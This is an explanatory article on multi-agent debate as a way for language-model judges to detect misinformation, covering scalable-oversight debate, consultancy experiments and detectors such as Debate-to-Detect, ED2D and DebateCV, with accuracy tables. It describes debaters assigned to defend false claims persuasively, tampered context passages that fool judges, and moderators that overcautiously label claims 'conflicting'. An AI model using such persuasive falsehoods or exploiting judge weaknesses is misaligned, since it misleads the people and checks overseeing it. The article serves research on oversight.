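# Multi-agent debate as a way for language-model judges to detect misinformation

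## What is multi-agent debate, and what does the judge do in it?

In multi-agent debate, several language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, argue about a question before they or someone else settles on an answer. In one common version, one model argues for a claim, another argues against it, and a third, the judge, reads their arguments and decides whether the claim is true. Researchers have tried the method on arithmetic, translation, medical diagnosis and misinformation detection.

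*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information "regardless of intent". An accidental wrong date in an encyclopedia entry therefore counts, as does a fabricated news story, and a detector doesn't need to consider the writer's motives.

Automatic detection is needed mainly because there is too much material for people to check. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, estimates that its team can check no more than "a tiny fraction" of what politicians, newspapers and social media users put out. The number of fact-checking projects also fell during 2025, when more than 30 stopped and only 10 started, according to *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the Duke Reporters' Lab's regular count. It found 437 active worldwide on June 1, 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook, ended its American fact-checking programme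 in early 2025. Language models have made false text cheaper to produce, translate and reword to evade detectors. But as Wei and colleagues point out, the same models can also check a claim against evidence and explain the result in ordinary language. Debate is one way of organising such checkers, in the hope that a model instructed to find flaws will catch some that a lone checker would miss.

### Judged debate and consensus debate

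Multi-agent debate can mean two rather different procedures, roughly consensus debate, in which the debating models settle the answer collectively, and judged debate, in which a judge settles it. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. Of the 151 designs in those studies, 52.3% had the debating models settle the answer collectively and 39.1% used a judge.

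Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed judged debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to check unaided. Two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge, who is human in their proposal, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Because only one debater can win, each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. The proposal rests on the hope that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

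Their illustration is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point simple enough to settle, rather than survey every fact about both places. In theory, more rounds allow a limited judge to settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues treated the hope as something to test by experiment. Their first experiment involved no language. Two programs competed to convince an image classifier by revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels revealed, the competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

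In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), language models fill every role. One model argues the affirmative side, another is told to disagree, and a third acts as judge. After each round, the judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution. If it has, the debate stops; if the round limit comes first, the judge extracts an answer from the whole transcript. The method was meant to improve answers to hard questions, because a single model that reviews its own work tends to stick to its first answer. On 200 arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% after reviewing its own work and 37.0% with debate. However, the judge tended to favour the side that ran on the same underlying model as itself. Although the system has opposing sides and a judge, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal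 (2026) classify it under discussion and voting in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, so the terminology is not yet settled.

Consensus debate comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and writes a new one, and this step repeats for a set number of rounds. No copy has to defend a fixed side, and there is no judge. In one of the paper's examples, a chest contains 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy makes an algebra mistake and answers 225 gems, while the second correctly answers 595. After reading the second copy's answer, the first revises its total to 560, which is still wrong, and a round later it agrees on 595. If the copies still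 differ at the end, a majority vote can decide the answer, as in the formal version in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025).

Du and colleagues found that debate improved factual accuracy as well as arithmetic. For short biographies of 524 computer scientists, accuracy rose from 66.0% with one model to 73.8% with debate. They also noticed that the models were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of how companies train them on human feedback. This is a worry for misinformation detection, because a false claim that every copy rates as plausible may meet no objection. Judged debate requires one debater to attack the claim, but it also requires another to defend it as persuasively as possible, even though it is false.

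### Consultancy, and what the judge gets to see

To test whether a second debater helps, experimenters need a comparison with only one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, without telling the judge which. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge. A chatbot would probably be right more than half the time, though.

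Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this even split makes consultancy a fairly easy baseline to beat. But when they let the consultant choose its own answer, it convinced the judge just as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judges and debaters were all people, and most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They argued over questions about science-fiction stories. The judge could not read the story, only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Choosing between two answers, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful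 Answers*, used a similar design with more persuasive model debaters and found a clear advantage for debate. A judge model that saw only the question and the two answers scored 48%, about the same as guessing. It scored 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88% under the same conditions.

A judge who sees only arguments depends on the debaters for the facts, so debate helps partly by giving the judge relevant information. Each debater presents the lines that help its side, and the judge therefore sees the lines that matter. In tests by Khan and colleagues, a judge model that could read the full story scored 92.5%, well above the same model's score when it saw only a debate. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern over a wider range of tasks. When only the debaters had the source article, judges did better with debate than when they answered without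 the article, but no better than when they could read it themselves. When debaters and judge had the same information, debate gave a small advantage over the judge answering alone, or none.

Fact-checking systems often show the judge the evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a single judge, a vote of five and an adversarial hearing all start from the same packet of evidence passages, and none of them can search for more. Debaters in the hearing can point the judge to something in the packet or explain why it matters, but they can't supply a missing document, so any benefit from debate has to come from better reading of the packet.

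### Prior knowledge and context passages

A judge model also has prior knowledge, which is what it can answer from its training alone. The experiments with science-fiction stories were designed to exclude prior knowledge. Because the stories were invented, judges could almost never guess the answer beforehand. In 91% of the debates Michael and colleagues collected, the judge's starting estimate was between 45% and 55%. A context passage is a text given to the model as evidence, such as a news article or an encyclopedia entry.

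When a claim is about the real world, the judge may well have learned an answer in training, and the passage may contradict it. For example, a passage might date the opening of the Suez Canal to 1889, when the model learned 1869. The judge should follow the passage if what it learned is wrong or out of date, as it will be for anything that happened after the training data end. But if someone has tampered with the passage, the judge should rely on its prior knowledge, so no general rule for choosing between them will work. Tampering is a realistic worry because Wei and colleagues describe attacks that plant false documents in the collections that fact-checking systems search.

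Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that debaters may reveal small parts of a text that is too long for the judge, but that debate works only if what they reveal cannot itself be a lie. A verified quotation from a genuine source meets that condition. But a quotation from an altered passage, a context passage in which someone has replaced the right answer with a wrong one, can match the passage exactly and still be false, so a tool that verifies quotations does not protect the judge.

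Prior knowledge also affects how much a debate can help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer before and after a debate about little-known technologies. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but changed little with consultancy (51.25% before, 48.75% after). Some of the judge models started at about 85%, which left their accuracy more room to fall than to rise. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = .068).

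### Counting the judge's mistakes

A judge can accept a false passage as true, which is a miss, or reject a true one as false, which is a false alarm. The table gives invented counts for a test with 200 passages, 50 of them false.

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passages | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| True passages | 20 (false alarms) | 130 | 150 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, which is 40 plus 130 out of 200, or 85%. Precision is the share of rejected passages that are false, 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of false passages that the judge rejects, 40 out of 50, or 80%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 0.73. It falls closer to the lower of the two, so a judge can't get a high F1 just by rejecting every passage.

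Accuracy alone can be misleading, because a judge that accepted all 200 passages would score 75% without detecting any of the false ones. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for false and true passages. The judge in the table scores 0.81, while a judge that accepts everything scores 0.43.

Terms vary between papers, and Elasky and colleagues use "false positive" for a judge's endorsement of a wrong answer, which is a miss in the sense used above. On three of the five pairs of models they tested, debate cut the miss rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the false alarm rate stayed roughly flat. Accuracy alone would not have shown which kind of mistake had become less common.

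### One debate from start to finish

In the Suez Canal example, an experimenter changes the opening date in a short encyclopedia passage from November 1869 to November 1889 and leaves the rest unchanged. The offset is the difference between the false value and the true one, here 20 years. The judge and both debaters receive the altered passage. The experimenter instructs one debater to defend the date and the other to attack it. The debate lasts two rounds. In each round the debaters write at the same time, so neither sees the other's statement until both have finished.

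In the opening statements, the defender quotes the sentence with the date. It adds that the passage correctly names Ferdinand de Lesseps as the man who led the canal project, gives the month as well as the year, and contains no contradiction. The attacker states that the canal opened in 1869, after about ten years of digging that began in 1859.

Each debater now reads the other's opening and replies. The defender objects that its opponent has cited no document, while the judge has a document in front of it. It adds that large works often run late and that this one faced cholera and a dispute over forced labour, so thirty years is quite believable. The attacker responds to the remark that nothing contradicts the passage. It argues that in August 1882 British ships carried troops along the canal and landed them at Ismailia, about halfway down, which they could hardly have done seven years before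 the canal opened.

The judge then reads the passage and the transcript and gives a verdict with reasons. The quotation is genuine, but it only repeats the sentence in dispute. The cholera and the labour dispute did happen, but they show only that a delay was possible, not that the canal opened in 1889. The landing at Ismailia is a separate event that the judge can check against its prior knowledge, and it fits 1869, not 1889. The judge correctly rejects the passage. If it had given more weight to the document, it would have accepted a false passage, and the experimenter would have recorded a miss.

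In a third round, the defender might answer the point about 1882 by saying that the ships had used a finished stretch of an unfinished canal. That is untrue but plausible, and a judge model with patchy knowledge of the campaign would have little to check it against.

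## How does a debate-based misinformation detector work, and how accurate is it?

The Suez Canal debate needed only two models to debate and one to judge, but detectors for real posts and news stories usually divide the work into more roles. In *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), Han, Zheng and Tang describe a system of the same name in which 14 agents work on each text. Each agent is a language model with written instructions for one role. All 14 run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so they differ only in their instructions and in how much of the debate they have read.

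### From a post to a verdict

GPT-4o first labels the topic of the text in one or two words, such as politics, finance or health, then writes a short professional profile for each agent to suit that topic. In a health debate, for example, one debater's profile describes a public health expert with more than 15 years of experience and a master's degree. The profile can't add to the model's knowledge, but it may steer the model towards the kind of evidence such an expert would look for.

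Eight of the agents are debaters, four on each side. The affirmative side must argue that the text is real and the negative side that it is fake, and neither may change position. The process has five stages, and the debaters speak in the first four. They make opening statements, then rebut each other by pointing out weak points and inconsistencies. In the third stage, a free debate, they can introduce new evidence and return to unresolved points. This normally lasts one round, although Han and colleagues found that more rounds worked better for longer texts. The debaters then make closing statements, and the fifth stage is judgement.

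Before each turn, the model summarizes the debate in a shared memory that records both sides' arguments, evidence and rebuttals, along with any unresolved contradictions. The next speaker reads this summary instead of the whole transcript, which reduces the amount of text to read and discourages repetition. Debaters also receive the original text every time. But the judging instructions that Han and colleagues published include only the summary, not the original text, so the judges depend on what the summary keeps. If it shortened "opened in November 1889" to "gives an exact opening date", the judges would not see the year and so could not question it.

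Six judges review the debate after the closing statements. One writes a neutral summary. The other five each score one quality: factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity or ethics. They each divide seven points between the two sides in whole numbers, for example 5 to 2.

The two sides' totals are whole numbers that add up to 35, so a tie is impossible. The side with 18 points or more wins.

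Adding up the judges' points can give a different result from counting their votes. If three judges favour the affirmative side by 4 to 3 and two favour the negative side by 6 to 1, the negative side wins by 21 to 14 despite having fewer judges. Factuality accounts for only seven of the 35 points, so a false claim can gain points for clarity. Because one side has to win, the system can't label a post unverifiable.

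### The liquor debate

Han and colleagues illustrate the process with a claim, posted on the Chinese social network Weibo, that drinking high-proof liquor can prevent COVID-19 infection. The affirmative side opens with anecdotes and a misquoted remark by a doctor, and the negative side answers with epidemiology. In the rebuttals, the negative side uses the original interview to show that the doctor did not endorse the claim. The affirmative side responds by questioning whether the mainstream media can be trusted. Later it brings up traditional Chinese spirits, and the negative side counters with the World Health Organization's figures for how much ethanol it takes to inactivate the virus. The judges then score the debate.

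| Quality | Affirmative (real) | Negative (fake) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2 | 5 |
| Source reliability | 1 | 6 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 5 |
| Clarity | 3 | 4 |
| Ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 25 |

The system correctly labels the post as fake. The affirmative side came closest on clarity, where a weak factual case costs least.

However, Debate-to-Detect has no search tool. The details of the interview and the ethanol figures came from GPT-4o's prior knowledge, and no step checks them. A debater could also invent an interview, and the judges would have to decide whether it sounded genuine. This matters less for a famous health rumour, which the model's training data probably covers well, than for a claim about last week's news.

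### Detection results

Han and colleagues tested the system on two datasets. After some cleaning, Weibo21 contained 2,373 fake and 2,461 real Weibo posts, with an average length of about 100 words. FakeNewsDataset contains 466 fake and 466 real news items, which are about twice as long on average.

The experimenters compared Debate-to-Detect with four simpler ways of using GPT-4o: answering directly, reasoning step by step before answering, repeatedly criticising and revising its own answer, and plain debate. In plain debate, two debaters without expert profiles argued for four rounds before a single judge. The experimenters also tested BERT and RoBERTa, older and far smaller language models that they fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples of real and fake text. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

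| Method | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 67.28 | 67.09 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 74.02 | 73.07 |
| GPT-4o, revising its own answer | 76.00 | 73.40 |
| Plain debate | 76.52 | 74.97 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 77.77 | 77.96 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 80.58 | 80.71 |
| Debate-to-Detect | 81.97 | 81.94 |

Plain debate was only 0.52 percentage points more accurate than one model revising its own work on Weibo21, and 1.57 points more accurate on FakeNewsDataset. Debate-to-Detect's additions to plain debate raised accuracy by another 5.45 and 6.97 points. Debate-to-Detect was only 1.39 and 1.23 points more accurate than RoBERTa, but it needs no task-specific training and leaves a transcript that a person can read, whereas RoBERTa needs labelled training examples and gives no reasons for its verdicts.

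The published percentages imply that Debate-to-Detect missed about 414 of the 2,373 fake posts in the cleaned Weibo21 dataset and wrongly flagged about 448 of the 2,461 real ones. These error rates are about 17% and 18%, so the system isn't heavily biased towards either verdict.

GPT-4o might have read some of these stories, or articles debunking them, during training. To check, Han and colleagues collected 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025, after the date they give for the end of the model's training data. Debate-to-Detect reached 83.92% accuracy on these items, compared with 78.69% for plain debate and 74.50% for a direct answer, a result that memory of the particular stories can't explain. Its lead over a direct answer was about 9 percentage points, down from about 15 on Weibo21.

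Two further checks tested for bias in the judging. On 200 items from FakeNewsDataset, reversing the order of the speakers changed 12 verdicts, and calling the sides "Supporter" and "Skeptic" instead of "Affirmative" and "Negative" changed nine. The debaters write with some randomness, so repeating the debates unchanged would probably have changed a few verdicts too.

### The judging stage matters most

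Han and colleagues then ran ablations, which remove one component at a time to measure its contribution. Replacing the expert profiles with a generic one lowered F1 by 3.25 points on Weibo21 and 3.49 on FakeNewsDataset. Replacing the separate stages with four rounds of continuous discussion lowered it by 1.99 and 3.38 points. Judging the debate on factuality alone caused the largest drop, 3.61 and 5.10 points, but every reduced version still outperformed plain debate.

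Surprisingly, five judges who also considered clarity and ethics detected falsehood better than one judge who considered only the facts. This may be because fake stories often have poor sourcing or manipulative language. With five readings of the same debate, the judges' individual mistakes may also partly cancel out. The ablation removed the extra criteria and the extra readings together, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

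In another experiment, Han and colleagues changed the model at one stage at a time and kept GPT-4o at the others. The unmodified system scored an F1 of 81.55 on FakeNewsDataset in this run. Using the stronger GPT-4.1 as the judge raised the score by 3.03 points, while using the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo lowered it by 6.87 points, to 74.68. Both changes were larger than those at any other stage. With the weaker judge, the system did about as well as plain debate among GPT-4o agents, even though its eight debaters still used GPT-4o.

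*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* supports part of this with a different design. In its adversarial hearing, two models propose quotations as evidence, and an auditor model, which acts much like a judge, decides what each quotation establishes. The outcome depended largely on which model was the auditor and hardly at all on which models proposed the quotations. But a larger auditor did not make the decided verdicts more reliable, since between 77% and 81% of them were correct whichever model was the auditor.

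### The posts left out, and the cost of a verdict

The Weibo21 results above come from a cleaned version of the dataset. Han and colleagues removed the longest 5% of texts, along with posts they considered ambiguous or unverifiable. One such post reads, in translation, "The stock market is booming again", and is labeled fake. Another says only "Repost on Weibo" and is labeled real. Posts like the second contain no claim to debate, so a detector that sees only the text can only guess the label.

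Han and colleagues report that recall was 72.20% on the original collection of 5,751 posts, compared with 82.55% on the cleaned posts, and that F1 was 76.79 compared with 81.97. These percentages imply that the number of missed fakes rose from 414 on the cleaned posts to about 777 on the original collection, while false alarms stayed at around 445. The original collection has only 422 more fakes than the cleaned one, so if the verdicts on the shared posts stayed roughly the same, Debate-to-Detect classified more than 80% of the removed fakes as real. That makes sense because a vague post gives the negative side little to attack.

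GPT-4o's score when answering directly also fell, from 67.28 to 61.99, so debate kept its lead of almost 15 points. The cleaned figures are a fair measure of how debate handles checkable claims, but the figures for the full collection are a better guide to how it would handle an unfiltered stream of posts. Cleaning made little difference on FakeNewsDataset, where F1 on the original items was 81.38.

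The number of model calls also limits the detector. Each verdict takes at least 15: one to find the topic, eight for the speeches, one for the neutral summary and five for the scores. Writing the profiles and updating the shared memory require more. Han and colleagues acknowledge that 14 agents are expensive and suggest that monitoring social media in real time might require shorter debates or lighter models.

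### ED2D adds evidence

Debate-to-Detect's most obvious gap is that its debaters argue from memory. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an extended version called ED2D, which looks for evidence during the free debate. The teams, stages and judging panel stay much the same.

To find evidence, a language model first picks out up to five important names or concepts from the claim. The system searches Wikipedia for these terms and retrieves a ranked list of passages. A model then labels each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral toward the claim. The debaters can use the supporting and refuting passages in their arguments, and the neutral ones remain available to the judges.

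Han, Ma and colleagues tested ED2D on the two earlier collections and on a new one, Snopes25. Snopes25 contains 448 claims (252 false and 196 true) that editors at the American fact-checking site Snopes investigated between January and June 2025. They also gave the simpler methods retrieved evidence to make the comparison fairer. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Weibo21 | FakeNewsDataset | Snopes25 |
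|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 67.11 | 66.31 | 60.04 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer with evidence | 74.26 | 73.34 | 69.41 |
| Plain debate | 77.02 | 74.79 | 68.53 |
| Plain debate with evidence | 78.51 | 77.24 | 70.72 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 79.82 | 81.17 | 75.26 |
| Debate-to-Detect | 82.17 | 81.65 | 74.11 |
| ED2D | 83.59 | 84.45 | 77.90 |

ED2D did best on all three collections. Adding evidence to Debate-to-Detect improved its results by 1.42 points on Weibo21, 2.80 on FakeNewsDataset and 3.79 on Snopes25. Adding evidence to a direct answer, without debate, improved results by 7 to 9 points. On Snopes25, GPT-4o with a few Wikipedia passages and no debate was slightly more accurate than debate without the passages. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come from drawing out facts the model learned in training, which a search can supply with less computation.

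Snopes25 is the hardest of the three. Calling every claim false would be right 56% of the time, and GPT-4o's direct answers were right only 60% of the time. Debate-to-Detect scored 74.11% here and RoBERTa 75.26%. The gap is about five claims out of 448, too few to show that RoBERTa is the better detector. Still, 14 agents running on a large model did not beat a small classifier that reads the text once. Even on FakeNewsDataset, RoBERTa has the higher F1 in this comparison, 82.19 against 81.94, although the original Debate-to-Detect results gave RoBERTa only 80.71. A lead of about a point over a fine-tuned classifier depends on how well the experimenters trained it.

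ED2D correctly classified about 12 more Snopes25 claims than RoBERTa, which is encouraging but not decisive on a set of 448. It missed 49 of the 252 false claims (19%) and wrongly flagged 50 of the 196 true ones (26%). These errors matter because Han, Ma and colleagues found that ED2D's explanations could also persuade human readers when its verdict was wrong.

One example shows that judges can have relevant evidence and reach the right verdict, yet still rely partly on reasoning that doesn't address the claim. The claim, which is true, was that flushing a toilet with the lid open releases pathogens into the air. The affirmative side cited material from Wikipedia on how flushing creates airborne droplets. The negative side replied that there was little direct evidence of people falling ill this way. The judges sided with the affirmative, partly because they thought it had appropriately used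 the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a plausible harm before it is fully proven. That may be a good reason to close the lid, but it has no bearing on whether pathogens get into the air. The negative side's objection didn't address the claim either, since it concerned illness.

### Detectors that train the judge

If judging is the decisive stage, training a judge for the task might improve the detector. Two other detectors from 2025 train their judges in different ways.

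TruEDebate, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *The Truth Becomes Clearer Through Debate!*, also uses two opposing teams, but a purpose-built classifier gives the verdict. The debaters run on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. They make opening statements, cross-examine and rebut each other, and give closing statements. A language model then writes a report on the debate, considering factors such as whether the story gives verifiable details, cites reliable sources or uses emotional language.

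The classifier uses a fine-tuned BERT model to turn each contribution to the debate into a list of numbers, then adds information about the speaker's role. It links contributions that follow or answer one another into a network. A second model passes information along these links, so it can evaluate a rebuttal together with the argument it disputes. Finally, the classifier compares the whole debate with the original news text and estimates the probability that the story is fake.

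Liu and colleagues tested TruEDebate on an English collection, ARG-EN, and a Chinese one, ARG-CN, where it achieved macro-F1 scores of 0.803 and 0.795. The best earlier system, which feeds a language model's reasoning into a small classifier without any debate, scored 0.790 and 0.784. TruEDebate's accuracy on the English collection was 89.2%, but labeling every story as real would score 81.4%. Its F1 score for fake stories was only 0.674.

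The ablations are more informative. The table gives macro-F1 for the full system and for reduced versions, next to the simple alternatives.

| System | ARG-EN | ARG-CN |
|---|---|---|
| TruEDebate | 0.803 | 0.795 |
| Without the debate | 0.780 | 0.767 |
| Without the trained classifier | 0.729 | 0.737 |
| Fine-tuned BERT alone | 0.765 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.691 | 0.725 |

Removing the debate lowered TruEDebate's scores by 2.3 and 2.8 points on a 100-point scale, while removing the trained classifier lowered them by 7.4 and 5.8. Without the classifier, TruEDebate did worse than BERT alone. The debate helps somewhat, mainly by giving extra material to a judge trained on thousands of labelled stories.

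*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language model as the judge. Its system, DebateCV, has only two debaters, who receive the same evidence passages. After every round, a moderator summarises the arguments and decides whether more debate would be useful. When the debate ends, the moderator acts as the judge and chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. Unlike Debate-to-Detect, the system can decline to call a claim true or false.

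One test claim is that the US Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett as a Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. Most of the evidence gave that date, but some mentioned October 27, and GPT-4o working alone concluded that the evidence conflicted. In the debate, the negative side argued that "confirmed" could refer to October 27, the day she formally took up her duties. This was a poor argument, but it showed that the two dates belonged to different events, so the moderator correctly judged the claim supported.

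Untrained moderators were often too cautious. When Meta's Llama 3.1 was the moderator, the system wrongly returned "conflicting evidence" in 26.2% of cases, roughly twice the rate of the same model working alone. He and colleagues suspect that the moderator tends to agree with both debaters. A model told to argue against a well-supported claim will always produce an argument, and an untrained moderator may treat the existence of two arguments as evidence of a real dispute.

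To train the moderator, He and colleagues ran debates on 3,068 claims with known correct verdicts. When the moderator was right, they used its own response as a training example. When it was wrong, another language model wrote a justification that led from the debate to the correct verdict, and they trained the moderator to prefer this version to its original one. The rate of mistaken "conflicting evidence" verdicts fell to 1.5%. The figures here come from the July version of the paper. The current version, revised in December 2025, calls the training method Debate-SFT.

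The test used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Training the Llama moderator raised DebateCV's accuracy from 68.6% to 83.4% with evidence chosen by human fact-checkers, and from 53.4% to 72.0% with evidence from an automatic search. A single Llama model trained for fact-checking without debate reached 80.4% and 70.2% under the same conditions, which is 3.0 and 1.8 points lower than DebateCV. This difference may not be due to the debate format, because DebateCV's debaters ran on GPT-4o-mini, which the single-model system didn't use.

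The trained system also reached 65.0% accuracy without any evidence, so a good part of its accuracy must come from prior knowledge or from patterns in the kinds of claims that fact-checkers choose. It may therefore be less accurate on other kinds of claims.

DebateCV is cheap to run, at about 2.1 US cents per claim according to He et al. A single model costs 0.6 cents, and three GPT-4o models voting would cost 2.8 cents. DebateCV uses two debaters and one moderator, so it also avoids most of the model calls that Debate-to-Detect needs.

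### Newer designs from 2026

Several detectors from 2026 change when the system searches and when the judge decides. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), each debater writes a new search query every round, so it can look for evidence on the point its opponent has just raised. The system combines consensus debate with judged debate. The debate ends if both debaters reach the same answer and a measure of their stability is high enough, and a judge decides only if they still disagree in the last round.

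*MRAFnd* (2026), which examines a story's pictures as well as its text, also uses a judge only when two analyst models reach different verdicts. One analyst receives the findings that favour the story, the other receives the findings against it, and each writes a report with a verdict. Skipping the judge saves computation, but if both analysts make the same mistake, no third model will review it.

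Other designs put more effort into checking what the debaters cite. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes a system called GAVEL, which requires debaters to tie every part of a claim to a specific piece of evidence and uses ordinary code to confirm that the quoted words appear there. This would stop a debater from inventing an interview in the liquor debate, but it can't confirm that a genuine quotation means what the debater says it means. Another system, PROClaim, searches for more evidence as the debate develops and uses three judges from different model families. In tests on small samples, the judges disagreed about roughly half of the claims and tended to make different mistakes. This variety is useful in a panel, and Debate-to-Detect probably lacks it because all its judges use the same model.

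Unlike Debate-to-Detect, which must always give a verdict, the adversarial hearing in that study can abstain. Code derives the verdict from the quotations that pass the audit, and the hearing abstains if none do. It abstained on almost half of the 300 test claims, so it got fewer right than a single judge reading the same evidence. A person would then have to check the undecided claims, while Debate-to-Detect would have labelled them all real or fake, including those for which it had no good evidence.

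## Is it the debate that helps, or the extra computation?

Debate-to-Detect beat a direct GPT-4o answer by about 15 percentage points on Weibo21, but it makes at least 15 model calls per verdict instead of one. Because a language model's answers vary between calls, one could also use 15 calls to ask the same question repeatedly and take the most common answer. This method, called self-consistency, involves no discussion. To find out whether discussion adds anything, experimenters should compare a debate with a vote over as many independent answers as the debate has model calls.

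Voting can help a lot when a model's errors are independent. If a model is right 70% of the time, a majority of three independent answers is right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine 90%. But a model that has learned a false date tends to repeat it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked judge models the same questions several times and measured how closely each model's mistakes coincided, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The score was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, and extra votes hardly changed the accuracy. Voting is therefore a fair baseline for debate, but not always a strong one.

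### The case for voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran consensus debates among five agents on seven sets of questions, covering subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. They compared the results with a vote over the answers the agents gave before reading one another's. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the best of nine debate variants in the middle column.

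| Model | One answer | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.05 | 73.77 | 76.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.03 | 69.90 | 72.42 |

The vote beat debate even though it used far fewer model calls. However, most of the gap with Qwen comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate variant 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. With Llama, the vote still led by about two points on those six. These results support the claim that debate adds little more strongly than the claim that it does harm.

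Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model that resembles drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an agent's urn holds six white balls for the right answer and four black ones for a wrong answer, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same leanings and adds a ball of the matching colour for each. On average, three of the five answers are right, which makes nine white balls out of 15, still 60%. One debate may push the agent towards the truth and another away from it, but the expected change is zero:

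E[pₜ | earlier rounds] = pₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the agent's probability of giving the right answer after round t. A quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale. Voting, by contrast, gains accuracy just from having more agents. Five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time.

The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that agents only count answers, so that a sound argument has no more influence than a silly one. If real models respond more strongly to sound arguments, debate should move them towards the truth on average. Choi and colleagues showed how much this could matter by using the answer key to stop any agent from abandoning a correct answer. In their longest debates, this raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 82.9%. No real system has the answer key, and when they used the majority's answer instead, accuracy reached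 only about 76%, slightly below the plain vote.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting using the same number of answers. Three agents debated for three rounds, giving nine answers in total, and the vote used nine independent answers from the same model. They repeated this with 23 models whose weights are public. All were fairly small, because the largest models already score so well on these tests that they leave little room for improvement. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

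| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the four tasks, the comparison most often reported in its favour. But it only tied with the vote on three tasks, and lost to it on common-sense questions. It also processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as the vote did, because the agents had to reread one another's answers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that, with a fixed token budget, the tokens an agent uses to read its peers' answers are unavailable for its own reasoning. Independent answers therefore do at least as well, unless the peers supply something that raises the highest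 accuracy the agent could reach.

Ferreira and colleagues also gave the agents personalities, to test whether more varied debaters would do better. Even a team with three almost identical personalities scored 4 to 7 points lower than agents without personalities on the school maths, academic and common-sense questions. Expert profiles did help Debate-to-Detect, but its agents ran on GPT-4o and had profiles suited to the topic, while Ferreira and colleagues' personalities included a "Zen master communicating in koans". The two results are therefore hard to compare.

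### When agents read a false passage

None of these comparisons gave the agents a misleading text, which a misinformation detector has to handle. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied consensus debates in which every agent tries to answer correctly but some have read a false passage.

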